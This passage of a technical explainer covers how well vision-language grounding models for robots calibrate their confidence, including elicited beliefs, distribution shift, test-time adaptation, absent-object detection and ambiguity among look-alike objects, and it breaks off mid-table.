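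These diagrams may show Zhang and colleagues' own estimates before the final correction rather than the models' confidence, because the 1s and 0s that come from points and boxes can't produce a curve with values in between. If so, the diagrams are weak evidence about the models' confidence.

Accuracy was also much lower with the marks. On one test set from RefCOCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-VL found the right object 82.6% of the time by drawing a box and 64.3% by choosing a marked region. On one test set from RoboRefIt, a benchmark made for robots, the figures were 76.4% and 46.3%. For a developer who adds marks to get a probability for each object, the extra mistakes may outweigh the benefit of the probabilities.

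### Vague instructions and look-alikes

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether the elicited belief becomes more uncertain when a request gets harder. They rewrote each instruction at four levels of detail. The most detailed version gave the piece's number, colour and pattern; the next left out the number; the third gave only the colour; and the vaguest just told the model to place the next piece. The error rate rose from 0% with the most detailed version to 77% with the vaguest, and the average entropy of the belief rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, out of a maximum of 3.18 for 24 pieces.

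The entropy of the model's belief therefore rises as instructions get vaguer, but it is too high even for clear ones. When the instruction gave the piece's number, the model made no mistakes, yet the entropy was 1.29 nats, equivalent to between three and four equally likely pieces. A robot that asked for help whenever the entropy exceeded 1 nat would have asked about many requests it would have gotten right.

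The opposite happened when the researchers kept the instruction the same and added look-alikes. The error rate rose from 19% on a board where nothing resembled the target to 50% on a board where five other pieces had the same kind of pattern and the same line thickness. Entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats at each of the two steps, from the easiest board to one of medium difficulty and from there to the hardest, depending on the model and on whether it received images or text. If "place the spiral piece" were the model's only clue and six pieces fitted it equally well, an accurate belief would have an entropy of 1.79 nats, compared with zero when there is just one spiral.

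Probability moved to a different piece instead of spreading out across the pieces. When the model worked from images, its most probable piece changed on 38% of turns between the easiest board and the hardest. In 79% of those cases, the new top piece was one of the look-alikes, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The highest probability fell by an average of only 0.07 when the top piece changed and 0.06 when it stayed the same, so the model was almost as confident in the wrong spiral as in the right one. The GeoClassifier's top probability, by contrast, was clearly lower in rooms with a second object of the same class.

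*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It found that vision-language models' stated confidence changes little when researchers replace or remove parts of the preceding reasoning, or when that reasoning contains the models' own doubts. The link between stated confidence and visual evidence was the weakest of those it tested. If a model has mostly learned how often it is right on a type of question, its stated confidence can be accurate on average without reflecting the look-alikes on a particular board.

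A single number also can't distinguish uncertainty about the image from uncertainty about how to interpret the request. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to state one confidence for their description of the image and another for their reasoning. It combines the two with the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower value, so 0.3 for the image and 0.9 for the reasoning give 0.45. For a robot, low confidence in the image description would be a reason to take a closer look before asking the speaker anything.

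Better vision doesn't reliably lower the entropy either. When Poelitz and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions of the pieces, GPT-5's accuracy increased from 58% to 72%, but the average entropy of its belief rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.84 nats.

### How often the models asked

The models could have asked for clarification without any cut-off, but they rarely did. With images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instruction turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the AI partner in the original game had placed the wrong piece and on 11% of those where it had placed the right one. This suggests some ability to tell when a question is needed, although the mistakes were not GPT-5's own. With written descriptions instead of images, the two rates were nearly equal, at 29% and 27%.

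With each step towards vaguer instructions, the share of turns on which the newer models placed a piece fell by about 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1. Look-alikes had almost no effect on how often the models placed a piece, so the models placed the wrong one.

A cut-off on the entropy of the elicited belief would not have made up for this. With images, entropy predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-4.1, entropy did worse than the probability of the placed piece, which scored 0.65. One likely reason is that entropy doesn't show whether the model placed the piece it considered most likely. If the belief strongly favours one piece and the model places another, the entropy and the probability of the placed piece are both low, so only the probability would indicate a likely mistake.

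If GPT-4.1 had asked for help whenever the entropy was above its median, it would have caught 57% of its mistakes but also asked about 46% of its correct placements. Asking about a random half of the placements would have caught about 50% of the mistakes.

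## What happens to confidence when the data change?

The GeoClassifier was tested on ScanRefer with rooms and descriptions much like those it trained on. A robot in use also encounters dim kitchens, unfamiliar furniture and blurred camera frames. Researchers call this difference between training or calibration data and the data in use a distribution shift. When a shift lowers accuracy, confidence should fall too, so that the robot asks for help more often and the harm is limited. However, confidence often falls too little, partly because of how networks learn.

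### Why training makes logits too large

Training usually minimizes the NLL on labelled examples. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. Suppose a model picks the right cup in every training request and puts it d logits ahead of each of the other three. The loss per request is then

loss = ln(1 + 3 exp(−d))

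The training loss keeps falling as d, the top candidate's lead in logits, grows, so training keeps widening the lead even though the model's choices stay the same. Suppose the same model is right on only 80% of new requests, and its top candidate still leads by d. When the model is wrong, the correct referent trails by d logits, which adds d to the loss on that request.

| Lead d | Top probability | Loss on training requests | Loss on new requests |
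|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.60 |

The best lead for new requests is about 2.5, where the top probability equals the accuracy, but training pushes the lead well past that.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier's NLL on test images got worse late in training, while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. The network was therefore choosing the right label more often even as its probability estimates got worse. They also found that ECE was higher in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They don't claim to have proved that any of these factors caused the overconfidence.

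A temperature can undo the stretching on familiar data. If the lead is 8 logits, a temperature of 3.2 brings it back to 2.5. But this temperature is correct only while the model is right 80% of the time. If accuracy falls to 50% in a new kitchen and the lead stays at 8, the temperature would have to be 7.3. A robot that still used 3.2 would be overconfident by 30 percentage points. Guo and colleagues state that all the corrections they tested assume the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

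### Inputs far from the training data

Some networks can also become more confident as an input moves away from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and that every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. If you multiply an input by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two logits change at the same rate, the fastest-growing one exceeds the others by an ever larger margin, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

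Suppose the white cup's logit in the last region is 0.5α − 1 and the blue cup's is 0.2α + 1, so the white cup leads by 0.3α − 2. Its probability rises from 0.73 at α = 10 to 0.98 at α = 20 and 0.99995 at α = 40, although nothing about the input has made the white cup a better match. A temperature of 2 would lower the probability to 0.88 at α = 20, but only to 0.99 at α = 40. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option can detect such inputs.

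The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers on random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, multiplying a noise image by 8.1 was typically enough to raise the network's confidence to 99.9%. When they clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, its confidence was still above 95% for nearly all of them.

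Real photographs had a weaker effect. The same network's mean confidence fell from 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images to 0.74 on photographs of classrooms, which belong to none of its ten classes. This was still far above 0.10, the value that would indicate complete uncertainty.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images. In the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the mean confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10 without raising the error rate on normal images, but confidence on the classroom photographs did not fall. In a network trained on house numbers, confidence on the same photographs fell from 0.72 to 0.15. Training on noise therefore doesn't reliably lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs.

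The proof also doesn't cover every grounding model. Many recent models are transformers, which contain operations that are not piecewise linear. CLIP's logits are bounded too, because they are similarity scores between −1 and 1 multiplied by a scale factor. At a scale of 100, two logits can still differ by up to 200, so the bound does little to prevent overconfidence.

### Calibration on corrupted pictures

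Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test of ordinary shifts in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They fitted a temperature on clean pictures, which gave a low ECE when the distortion was mild. As the distortion got stronger, accuracy fell and the ECE rose markedly.

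Temperature scaling still did better than no correction on these images. But when Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the input data in a task that involved predicting clicks on advertisements, the scaled model had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one.

Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several independently trained networks, held up better than most other methods. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under medium or strong distortion, so the benefit didn't come just from having more parameters. Even for ensembles, calibration got worse as the distortion increased.

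These results are for networks from 2019, mainly convolutional ones, each trained on a single dataset. Minderer and colleagues later found that the calibration of newer designs, especially those without convolutions, worsened less when the data changed.

### When one temperature carried over

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) got a much more encouraging result in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*. They tested 35 models, most of them versions of CLIP. They fitted each model's temperature on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested the scaled model on other collections, including sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Before scaling, the vision-language models were not consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained on ImageNet. After scaling, the average ECE was 0.05 for the vision-language models and 0.15 for the classifiers.

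The temperature also helped when the possible answers changed. A value fitted on CIFAR-10's ten classes lowered the ECE on ImageNet's sketches and renditions. A value fitted with broad labels such as "bag" also lowered the ECE on narrow ones such as "backpack", although fitting and testing with the same labels worked somewhat better. The ECE stopped improving after about 40 to 50 calibration images, even on tasks with hundreds of classes.

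Tu and colleagues then tried calibrating without real photographs. They had a language model describe each class and an image generator draw the descriptions. With one synthetic image per class, the average ECE on sketches fell from 0.17 to 0.07.

The difference from Ovadia and colleagues' results probably comes from the models. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because blurring a photograph is a different kind of shift from replacing it with a sketch. But Tu and colleagues also tested ImageNet classifiers on the sketches and renditions, and a temperature fitted on photographs worked badly for those classifiers. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of varied web pictures, so sketches are more familiar to it. Much of its calibration error also seems to come from a scale factor that is too high for most pictures, which a single temperature can correct.

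Both studies tested classification of whole images, and Tu and colleagues say that their findings may not transfer to detection or segmentation, which need additional modules. In grounding, calibration error also depends on how many similar objects are in view. The GeoClassifier was underconfident by 6.6 percentage points when the referent was the only object of its class and overconfident by 10.3 points when it was not. In a home where 61% of requests referred to the only object of its class, the classifier's average confidence would match its accuracy. In a home with ScanRefer's mix, where only 19% do, it would be overconfident by 7 points. The furniture and lighting could be identical in both homes, so a test for unfamiliar images would not detect the change.

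### Adapting a model while it is in use

When the data shift, some developers adapt the model to each new picture without using labels. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), for example, adjusts CLIP's text prompt until the model makes confident predictions on several altered copies of the picture. This often improves accuracy, but it rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right.

In the test by Jiang and colleagues mentioned earlier, TPT was the method that left most of CLIP's choices unchanged but raised its confidence in them. The test used photographs from ImageNet-A, which are hard to classify. The other three methods in the table below adapt CLIP's internal representations of the classes or use a store of earlier pictures.

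| Method | Choices unchanged | Rise in confidence on those (points) | Accuracy, all pictures | ECE, all pictures | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 47.8% | 8.3% | – |
| TPT | 82.9% | 12.9 | 52.0% | 16.7% | 8.2% |
| TDA | 89.9% | 8.8 | 49.0% | 15.2% | 8.8% |
| TPS | 65.9% | 29.7 | 58.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% |
| DPE | 61.2% | 29.5 | 58.1% | 35.3% | 11.1% |

The last column shows the effect of a remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose. It runs the model before and after adaptation and compares the entropy of the two distributions. If adaptation lowered the entropy, it raises the temperature for that picture until the entropy is back at its original value:

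T = the smallest value of at least 1 for which H(softmax(z_adapted / T)) = H(p_original)

where H is the entropy, z_adapted the logits after adaptation and p_original the probabilities before it. If adaptation raised the entropy or left it the same, the prediction stays as it is.

In the kitchen example with four cups, the white cup has a probability of 0.56 and the entropy is 0.99 nats. If adaptation doubled every logit, the white cup's probability would rise to 0.72 and the entropy would fall to 0.66 nats. With a confidence threshold of 0.65, the robot would stop asking, even though the request is just as unclear as before. A temperature of 2 would restore both the original entropy and the original probabilities, because every logit was doubled. Real adaptation changes some logits more than others and can put a different cup first. Adjusting the temperature can then restore the original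 entropy, but it keeps the new choice.

Jiang and colleagues tested five adaptation methods on ImageNet-A and three other shifted versions of ImageNet. Each method's ECE, averaged over the four datasets, was between 10.9% and 28.5%. The remedy reduced this to between 5.6% and 8.2%, while a temperature fitted on labelled data from the original distribution reduced it only to between 6.7% and 14.1%. Unadapted CLIP had an average ECE of 5.0%, so the remedy mostly recovers the calibration lost in adaptation. Unlike leaving CLIP unadapted, it also keeps adaptation's accuracy gain of about 1 to 7 percentage points.

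Restoring the original model's entropy works badly when that model was underconfident. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, CLIP was underconfident and had an ECE of 5.07%. DPE raised its confidence and lowered the ECE to 1.69%. Restoring the original entropy brought back the underconfidence and raised the ECE to 5.38%. A similar remedy for the GeoClassifier might cause needless questions about requests with only one object of the referent's class.

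Jiang and colleagues report accuracy, ECE and NLL, but not how well the corrected confidence ranks right choices above wrong ones, which matters most for deciding when to ask for help. The correction uses a different temperature for each image, so it could improve or worsen that ranking.

Adaptation with labels can also worsen calibration. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and found that fine-tuning raised its calibration error. Temperature scaling corrected this for some methods, but models tuned with a method called FLYP stayed overconfident.

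### When the second choice fails too

When a robot finds that it has gone to the wrong object, it can try its next most probable candidate. This works well only if the first mistake gives little reason to doubt the other scores. *Context-Aware Replanning with Pre-explored Semantic Map for Object Navigation* (Ko, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that searches its map for a table and goes to a chair. If the vision model tends to confuse chairs with tables, its other high-scoring candidates may also be chairs.

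The experiments compared several ways to choose a second candidate on two kinds of map. OpenMask3D stores separate objects, and the test covered 5,370 objects in ten scanned houses. VLMaps stores labelled points, and the test used ten simulated scenes. The table shows the share of searches that succeeded within two attempts. The last two rows give the best of several settings.

| Choice of second candidate | OpenMask3D | VLMaps |
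|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Random | 13.8% | 56.2% |
| Next-highest confidence | 17.1% | 67.0% |
| Confident, with high entropy | 18.2% | 81.0% |
| Confident, with consistent views | 18.8% | 82.7% |

The entropy here is over possible names for one object, such as "table", "desk" and "chair", not over the candidates. "Consistent views" means the model's predictions or image features for an object varied little between camera angles.

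On VLMaps, trying the next most confident candidate succeeded in 28% of the failed searches, while trying the best candidate by view consistency succeeded in 62%. This supports the idea that high-scoring candidates often fail together. Consistency worked well in all the settings, but the benefit of high entropy nearly vanished when the robot chose from the eight most confident points instead of four.

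The evidence from OpenMask3D is weaker. Ko and colleagues argue that its confidence is biased after a failure because choosing randomly between the two most confident remaining candidates succeeded more often than choosing the most confident one. But the success rates were 17.12% and 17.05%, a difference of about four objects. In most failed searches, the map also contained no correctly outlined object, so no way of choosing a second candidate could have helped.

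Shared errors also affect what a robot should believe after it asks a question. In the kitchen example, a "no" to the white cup raised the blue cup's probability to 0.77. That calculation assumes the original scores were sound. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that the model has misunderstood the phrase, in which case all four cups are equally likely. A "no" raises the probability of a misunderstanding from 20% to 30%, and the blue cup's probability is only 0.64. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot should ask again, but the 0.77 from simple rescaling would lead it to act.

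### Video with frames removed

A shift in the data can also remove information the model needs. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash fewer frames from the same videos. The model answered 300 five-option questions. In one test it stated its confidence, and in a separate test Ortiz read the probabilities it assigned to the five option letters. The table shows the results from the option-letter probabilities.

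| Frames shown | Accuracy | Mean top probability | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 | 4.7 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 6.3 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 | 8.8 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 | 8.5 |

Ortiz emphasizes that confidence hardly changed when the number of frames fell by two-thirds. But a calibrated model's confidence should follow its accuracy, not the number of frames it sees, and accuracy fell by only about one point when the six frames covered the whole video. Those frames may have been enough for most questions.

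The half-video tests are more worrying. Accuracy fell by about four to five points, while the top probability fell by one point in one test and stayed the same in the other. The model's overconfidence therefore nearly doubled. The margin and the entropy also barely moved, so neither would have triggered many more requests for help. With only 300 questions, some of the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

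Stated confidence responded better. When the model saw six frames instead of 18, its error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4% and its mean stated confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80. With a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, and the error rate on the answered questions stayed at about 9%. The system abstained more often when it had less information, as it should. These figures don't show that the fall in confidence was too small, although Ortiz still thinks it was.

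### What a fixed threshold does after a shift

Suppose a robot handles 100 requests in a familiar kitchen. On 60 of them, its confidence is 0.90 and it is right 54 times. On the other 40, its confidence is 0.60 and it is right 24 times. A right pick scores R and a wrong pick scores 0. Asking a question subtracts 0.2R and always gets a correct answer. The best confidence threshold for acting is therefore 0.8, so the robot acts on the first 60 requests and asks about the other 40.

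In a dim kitchen, the robot's own choices would be right in only 42 of the 60 cases and 16 of the 40. The result depends on whether and how its confidence changes.

| Kitchen | Confidence in the two groups | Questions | Wrong picks | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 and 0.60 | 40 | 6 | 86R |
| Dim, accurate confidence | 0.70 and 0.40 | 100 | 0 | 80R |
| Dim, unchanged confidence | 0.90 and 0.60 | 40 | 18 | 74R |
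| Dim, raised confidence | 0.95 and 0.82 | 0 | 42 | 58R |

If confidence doesn't change, the robot asks as often as before and makes three times as many mistakes. If adaptation raises its confidence without improving its choices, it stops asking altogether when it should ask about everything. A mild version of this occurred in Ortiz's test, where the share of questions with a top probability of at least 0.9 rose from 61% to 63% when the model saw fewer frames. A robot with that threshold would have asked slightly less often.

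The number of questions is also a poor warning sign, because a robot whose confidence hasn't changed asks 40 questions in either kitchen. Setting the threshold by conformal prediction doesn't avoid the problem, because requests from the dim kitchen are not exchangeable with those used for calibration. To notice the shift, somebody has to check some of the choices the robot was confident enough to act on.

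## Can the softmax tell ambiguity from an unfamiliar or missing object?

A robot can be unsure of its choice for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Situation | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The request fits several objects | "The cup", with two cups in view | Ask which one |
| The model doesn't know the object or the word | "The ramekin", a word missing from its training data | Ask the speaker to describe it or point |
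| The referent is not in the scene | The cup is in another room | Say so, or search elsewhere |
| The detector never proposed the referent | The cup is half hidden behind the kettle | Look again from another angle |

The cup is missing from the candidate set whether it is in another room or behind the kettle, so only another look can distinguish the two cases.

Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from the request itself, so more training would not remove it. If two identical cups are in view, even a perfect model can't know which one "the cup" means. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more training or a better view can supply. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a toy car from under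 a table but can't see the car. This uncertainty is epistemic, so the robot should move to get a better view. Zhang and colleagues' method of estimating confidence from outside the model has two separate uncertainty components, but a plain softmax gives only one distribution.

Sun and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it has more than one distinct meaning, such as "pick up the apple" when there are several apples. It is vague if a word has no sharp boundary, such as "closer" in "move closer to the table". In a room with several tables, that instruction is both, and the robot needs to know which table and how close. The "by" in "the cup by the sink" is vague too, because it is unclear whether a cup on the draining board counts.

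Sun and colleagues say that KnowNo, the conformal method described earlier, overlooks vagueness. This criticism seems too harsh, because KnowNo asked for help much more often about "next to" and "a few", which have no sharp boundaries, than about unclear names.

### Strong and weak matches look alike

Three candidates with logits of 12, 10 and 10 get softmax probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities, and so do −5, −7 and −7. Adding a number c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels:

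exp(zₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a high logit means a good match. With logits of 12, 10 and 10, all three objects fit the phrase well, so the robot should probably ask which one the speaker means. With logits of −5, −7 and −7, none of them fits. The softmax gives the first object a probability of about 0.79 in both cases, so a robot with a threshold of 0.65 would act in both.

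Looking at the logits themselves doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A model trained only with the softmax has the same loss for all three sets of logits, so training doesn't give a logit of 12 a fixed meaning. The overall level of the logits can vary from one scene to the next without affecting the loss.

The softmax also divides all the probability among the listed candidates. If the detector proposes only a kettle when the speaker asks for a cup, the kettle gets a probability of 1, whatever its logit. The margin is then at its maximum and the entropy is zero, so no cut-off on these signals would trigger a question. *VIRO* (2026), which presents a grounding method that can return an empty result, points out that a robot searching a building will often take pictures that don't contain its target.

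### When the detector misses the referent

Ma (2027), in *HKVLM*, splits grounding accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = (1 − share of referents the detector misses) × (1 − share of wrong choices among the rest)

Suppose the detector misses 10% of referents and the model chooses correctly on 80% of the other requests. Overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A softmax calibrated only on requests where the referent was a candidate could still give an average confidence of 80%, which is 8 percentage points too high.

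A developer can reduce misses by keeping more proposals, but the extra proposals include more distractors and duplicate boxes. With 300 proposals per picture, Ma's detector covered the referent at least 99.8% of the time on four test sets of everyday photographs. The model still chose a wrong box for about 55% to 60% of the referents.

### A "none of these" option

A simple way to open the candidate set is to add a candidate called "none of these", with its own logit z₀:

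p(none) = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

With the "none" logit z₀ fixed at 5, the probability of "none" is below 0.001 when the other logits are 12, 10 and 10, but 0.94 when they are 2, 0 and 0. The extra logit gives the others a fixed point of comparison, but this comparison is meaningful only if the model has been trained on requests for absent objects.

*Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains why vision-language models rarely refuse. The models' training usually covers only objects that are present, so "None" is always wrong, while even a random box sometimes overlaps the referent. Adding examples with absent objects to the training data made the models refuse too often, because writing "None" is much easier than placing a box accurately.

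Yang and colleagues trained a model to refuse when the object is absent, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from those that earn more reward. If the object is present, an accurate box earns 1, an inaccurate box 0 and a refusal −1. If it is absent, a refusal earns 1 and a box 0. The original model almost never refused, so when the object was absent its answers usually all earned 0, and there was no better answer to learn from. The method therefore forces a refusal into each group of answers that lacks one.

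The rewards imply a threshold for refusing. Let q be the probability that the object is present, and a the chance that the model's box is accurate if it is. Drawing a box earns qa on average, and refusing earns (1 − q) − q. Refusing is better when

q < 1 / (2 + a)

With a = 0.8, the model should refuse when q is below 0.36. If a mistaken refusal earned 0 instead of −1, the threshold would be 0.56. The method further discourages refusals by giving less weight to what the model learns from absent objects.

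Yang and colleagues report that their method balanced accurate boxes and correct refusals better than other training methods on three benchmarks. But training builds the refusal threshold into the model, so a developer can't easily adjust it when mistakes become more serious. Objects were absent in half of the 2,000 training examples, so the model may refuse too often or too rarely in a home where that share is different. The paper's "refusal calibration" corrects the model's tendency to always draw a box, but it doesn't produce calibrated probabilities.

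A "none" answer also covers three of the four situations in the table, so the robot still can't use it to choose between looking again, searching another room and asking what a ramekin is.

### A separate score for each object

The logistic function, also called the sigmoid, scores each object on its own, so it keeps the information that the softmax discards.

| Logits | Softmax | Separate scores |
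|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 10 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | all above 0.999 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 |
| −5, −7, −7 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.007, 0.001, 0.001 |

If these scores are accurate, the robot can ask which object the speaker means in the first case and say that it sees no match in the last.

Separate scores also have drawbacks. If two cups each score 0.95, both fit the phrase, but the robot has only about a 0.5 chance of picking the one the speaker means, so it can't compare 0.95 with the cost-based threshold from earlier. Unlike softmax training, training on separate scores also doesn't directly reward a model for ranking the referent above its distractors. A score of 0.50 can mean either that such objects fit the phrase half the time or that the model has no information about them.

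The scores also require complete training labels. Suppose "the cup" fits two cups equally well, but the data mark only the one the speaker meant. Each cup gets the label "fits" half the time, so the model learns a score of 0.5 for both. If the data marked every cup that fits, both scores would approach 1.

### Why models commit to one object

One label per phrase doesn't have to make a softmax model overconfident. If each of the two cups is the referent half the time and the model gives one of them a probability of p, its average loss is

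loss = −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.5, so in theory the model learns an even split. In practice, a large network can memorize which cup was right in each training picture. That lowers its training loss from 0.69 to nearly zero, so training favors putting nearly all the probability on one cup.

The training data also contains few ambiguous phrases, because most benchmarks use descriptions meant to identify one object. *Multi3DRefer* (2023) notes that earlier datasets for 3D scenes assumed a unique target, and adapts ScanRefer's descriptions so that the number of targets can vary. A model that writes boxes as text and is trained with one label per phrase also learns to write one box and stop. The robot then receives a single box even if the token probabilities are evenly split between two cups.

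*Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) tested whether models can list every object a request might mean. Its benchmark, CandVG, has 1,249 dialogues about photographs. Each starts with an ambiguous request, such as "Can you pass me the drink?", and continues with questions and answers that narrow it down. Annotators marked every object that was still plausible after each turn, which gave 4,833 test cases. Only one object was plausible in 2,549 of these cases, and more than one was plausible in the other 2,284.

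Each model was prompted to box all plausible objects, up to 15. When several objects were plausible, precision was the share of a model's boxes that were right, and recall was the share of plausible objects it boxed. F1 combines the two. The table shows four of the 18 models.

| Model | Accuracy, one object fits | Precision, several fit | Recall, several fit | F1, several fit | Drew two or more boxes when one object fitted |
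|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.326 | 0.441 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.538 | 0.542 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.617 | 0.649 | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.599 | 0.649 | 8.3% |

Qwen3.5 27B was the most accurate model when one object fitted, but when several did, it boxed only about a third of them. A model that always drew one correct box would get an F1 of about 0.47 on these cases, and 12 of the 18 models scored lower. Pairs of human annotators agreed at an F1 of about 0.94, so the low scores don't come from unclear labels.

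Some of the low recall comes from failing to find objects. When Inadumi and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B only the correct boxes to select from, its F1 rose to 0.601. But its recall was still only 0.491, so it left out about half of them. The word "select" in the prompt may have suggested that some boxes were wrong. Still, a failure to find objects can't explain these omissions, so the model probably also tends to settle on an answer too early.

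Results from the dialogues support this. Qwen3.5 27B failed to box 78% of the objects that the next turn ruled out, compared with 43% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3.5 27B found the object the speaker meant in 34% of dialogues when given only the first request, and in 79% when given just enough dialogue to identify the object. A robot that acted on the model's first choice would therefore have fetched the wrong object about two times in three.

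Qwen3.5 27B's recall rose by 0.087, to about 0.41, when it was told to list all plausible objects and then remove those the dialogue contradicted. The same instruction lowered recall in two of the three 4B models tested.

A robot could ask a question whenever the model draws more than one box. It would then ask needlessly on 74% of the clear requests with Qwen3 VL 4B and on 8% with GPT-5.6 Terra. A softmax over the objects might reveal candidates that the written answer leaves out, but CandVG did not measure the models' probabilities. In the puzzle study, look-alike pieces shifted probability to a wrong piece instead of spreading it out, which gives some reason for doubt that the softmax would reveal them.

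The dialogue may also help less when objects look alike. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) found that earlier turns largely cleared up ambiguous wording, especially where speakers had left words out, but did little to distinguish similar objects.

### Evidence for and against each patch

Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, try to separate a doubtful match from a lack of evidence. CLIP divides the picture into 196 patches. Their method leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a small network, which estimates for each patch the evidence that it belongs to the referent, e⁺, and the evidence that it doesn't, e⁻. These give a score and a measure called vacuity, which is 1 when there is no evidence at all:

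score = (1 + e⁺) / (2 + e⁺ + e⁻)

vacuity = 2 / (2 + e⁺ + e⁻)

With no evidence either way, the score is 0.5 and the vacuity is 1. With 10 units of evidence on each side, the score is still 0.5 but the vacuity is only 0.09. A sigmoid would give 0.5 in both cases.

Probabilities aren't normalized across patches, so a phrase can match several objects or none. When the referent is absent, training pushes the evidence in every patch towards zero. The method classifies the referent as absent if no patch has much evidence of either kind.

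Nautiyal and colleagues trained PROVE on gRefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that fit one object, several or none. They set the threshold on separate validation data so that PROVE would keep at least 90% of requests for objects that were present.

| Test set | AUROC, PROVE | AUROC, sigmoid version | Absent referents rejected | Present referents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.849 | 0.823 | 65.7% | 92.8% |
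| Objects | 0.813 | 0.789 | 66.9% | 86.9% |

AUROC is the chance that a random absent referent gets a higher absence score than a random present one. The sigmoid version had the same design and training on absent referents, so keeping track of evidence added only about 0.025 to the AUROC.

Most of the ability to detect absence came from the training examples. Without the term that pulls evidence towards zero, AUROC fell to 0.56 on people and 0.57 on objects, close to chance, so vacuity doesn't rise by itself when a referent is missing. Nautiyal and colleagues tested absence only on gRefCOCO, and it is unclear whether vacuity would rise for an unfamiliar object or word. They also note that vacuity is high in scenes with several plausible referents, so a robot could still mistake ambiguity for absence.

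PROVE also rejects some requests for objects that are present. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests are for absent objects. At the rates for the objects test set, PROVE would reject about 7 of those 10 but also about 12 of the other 90, so nearly two-thirds of the robot's "I can't see it" replies would be wrong.

### Checking the chosen object

Ma's HKVLM first picks the best-matching box and then uses a verification head, a small network that estimates whether the box supports the phrase. If this estimate or the match score is too low, the system gives no answer. Ma tested it on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a picture. Half of the named objects are absent. The absent ones are random objects, common objects, or objects that often appear alongside those in the picture (the adversarial test).

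Without verification, the system accepted 59% of the random absent objects, 67% of the common ones and 67% of the adversarial ones. With verification, these shares fell to 14%, 29% and 42%. Verification also lowered grounding accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on photographs where the referent was always present.

The results depended heavily on the training examples in which the object was absent. The last column of the next table is calculated from the accuracies that Ma reports.

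| Absent examples in training | Random absent objects accepted | Adversarial absent objects accepted | Present objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
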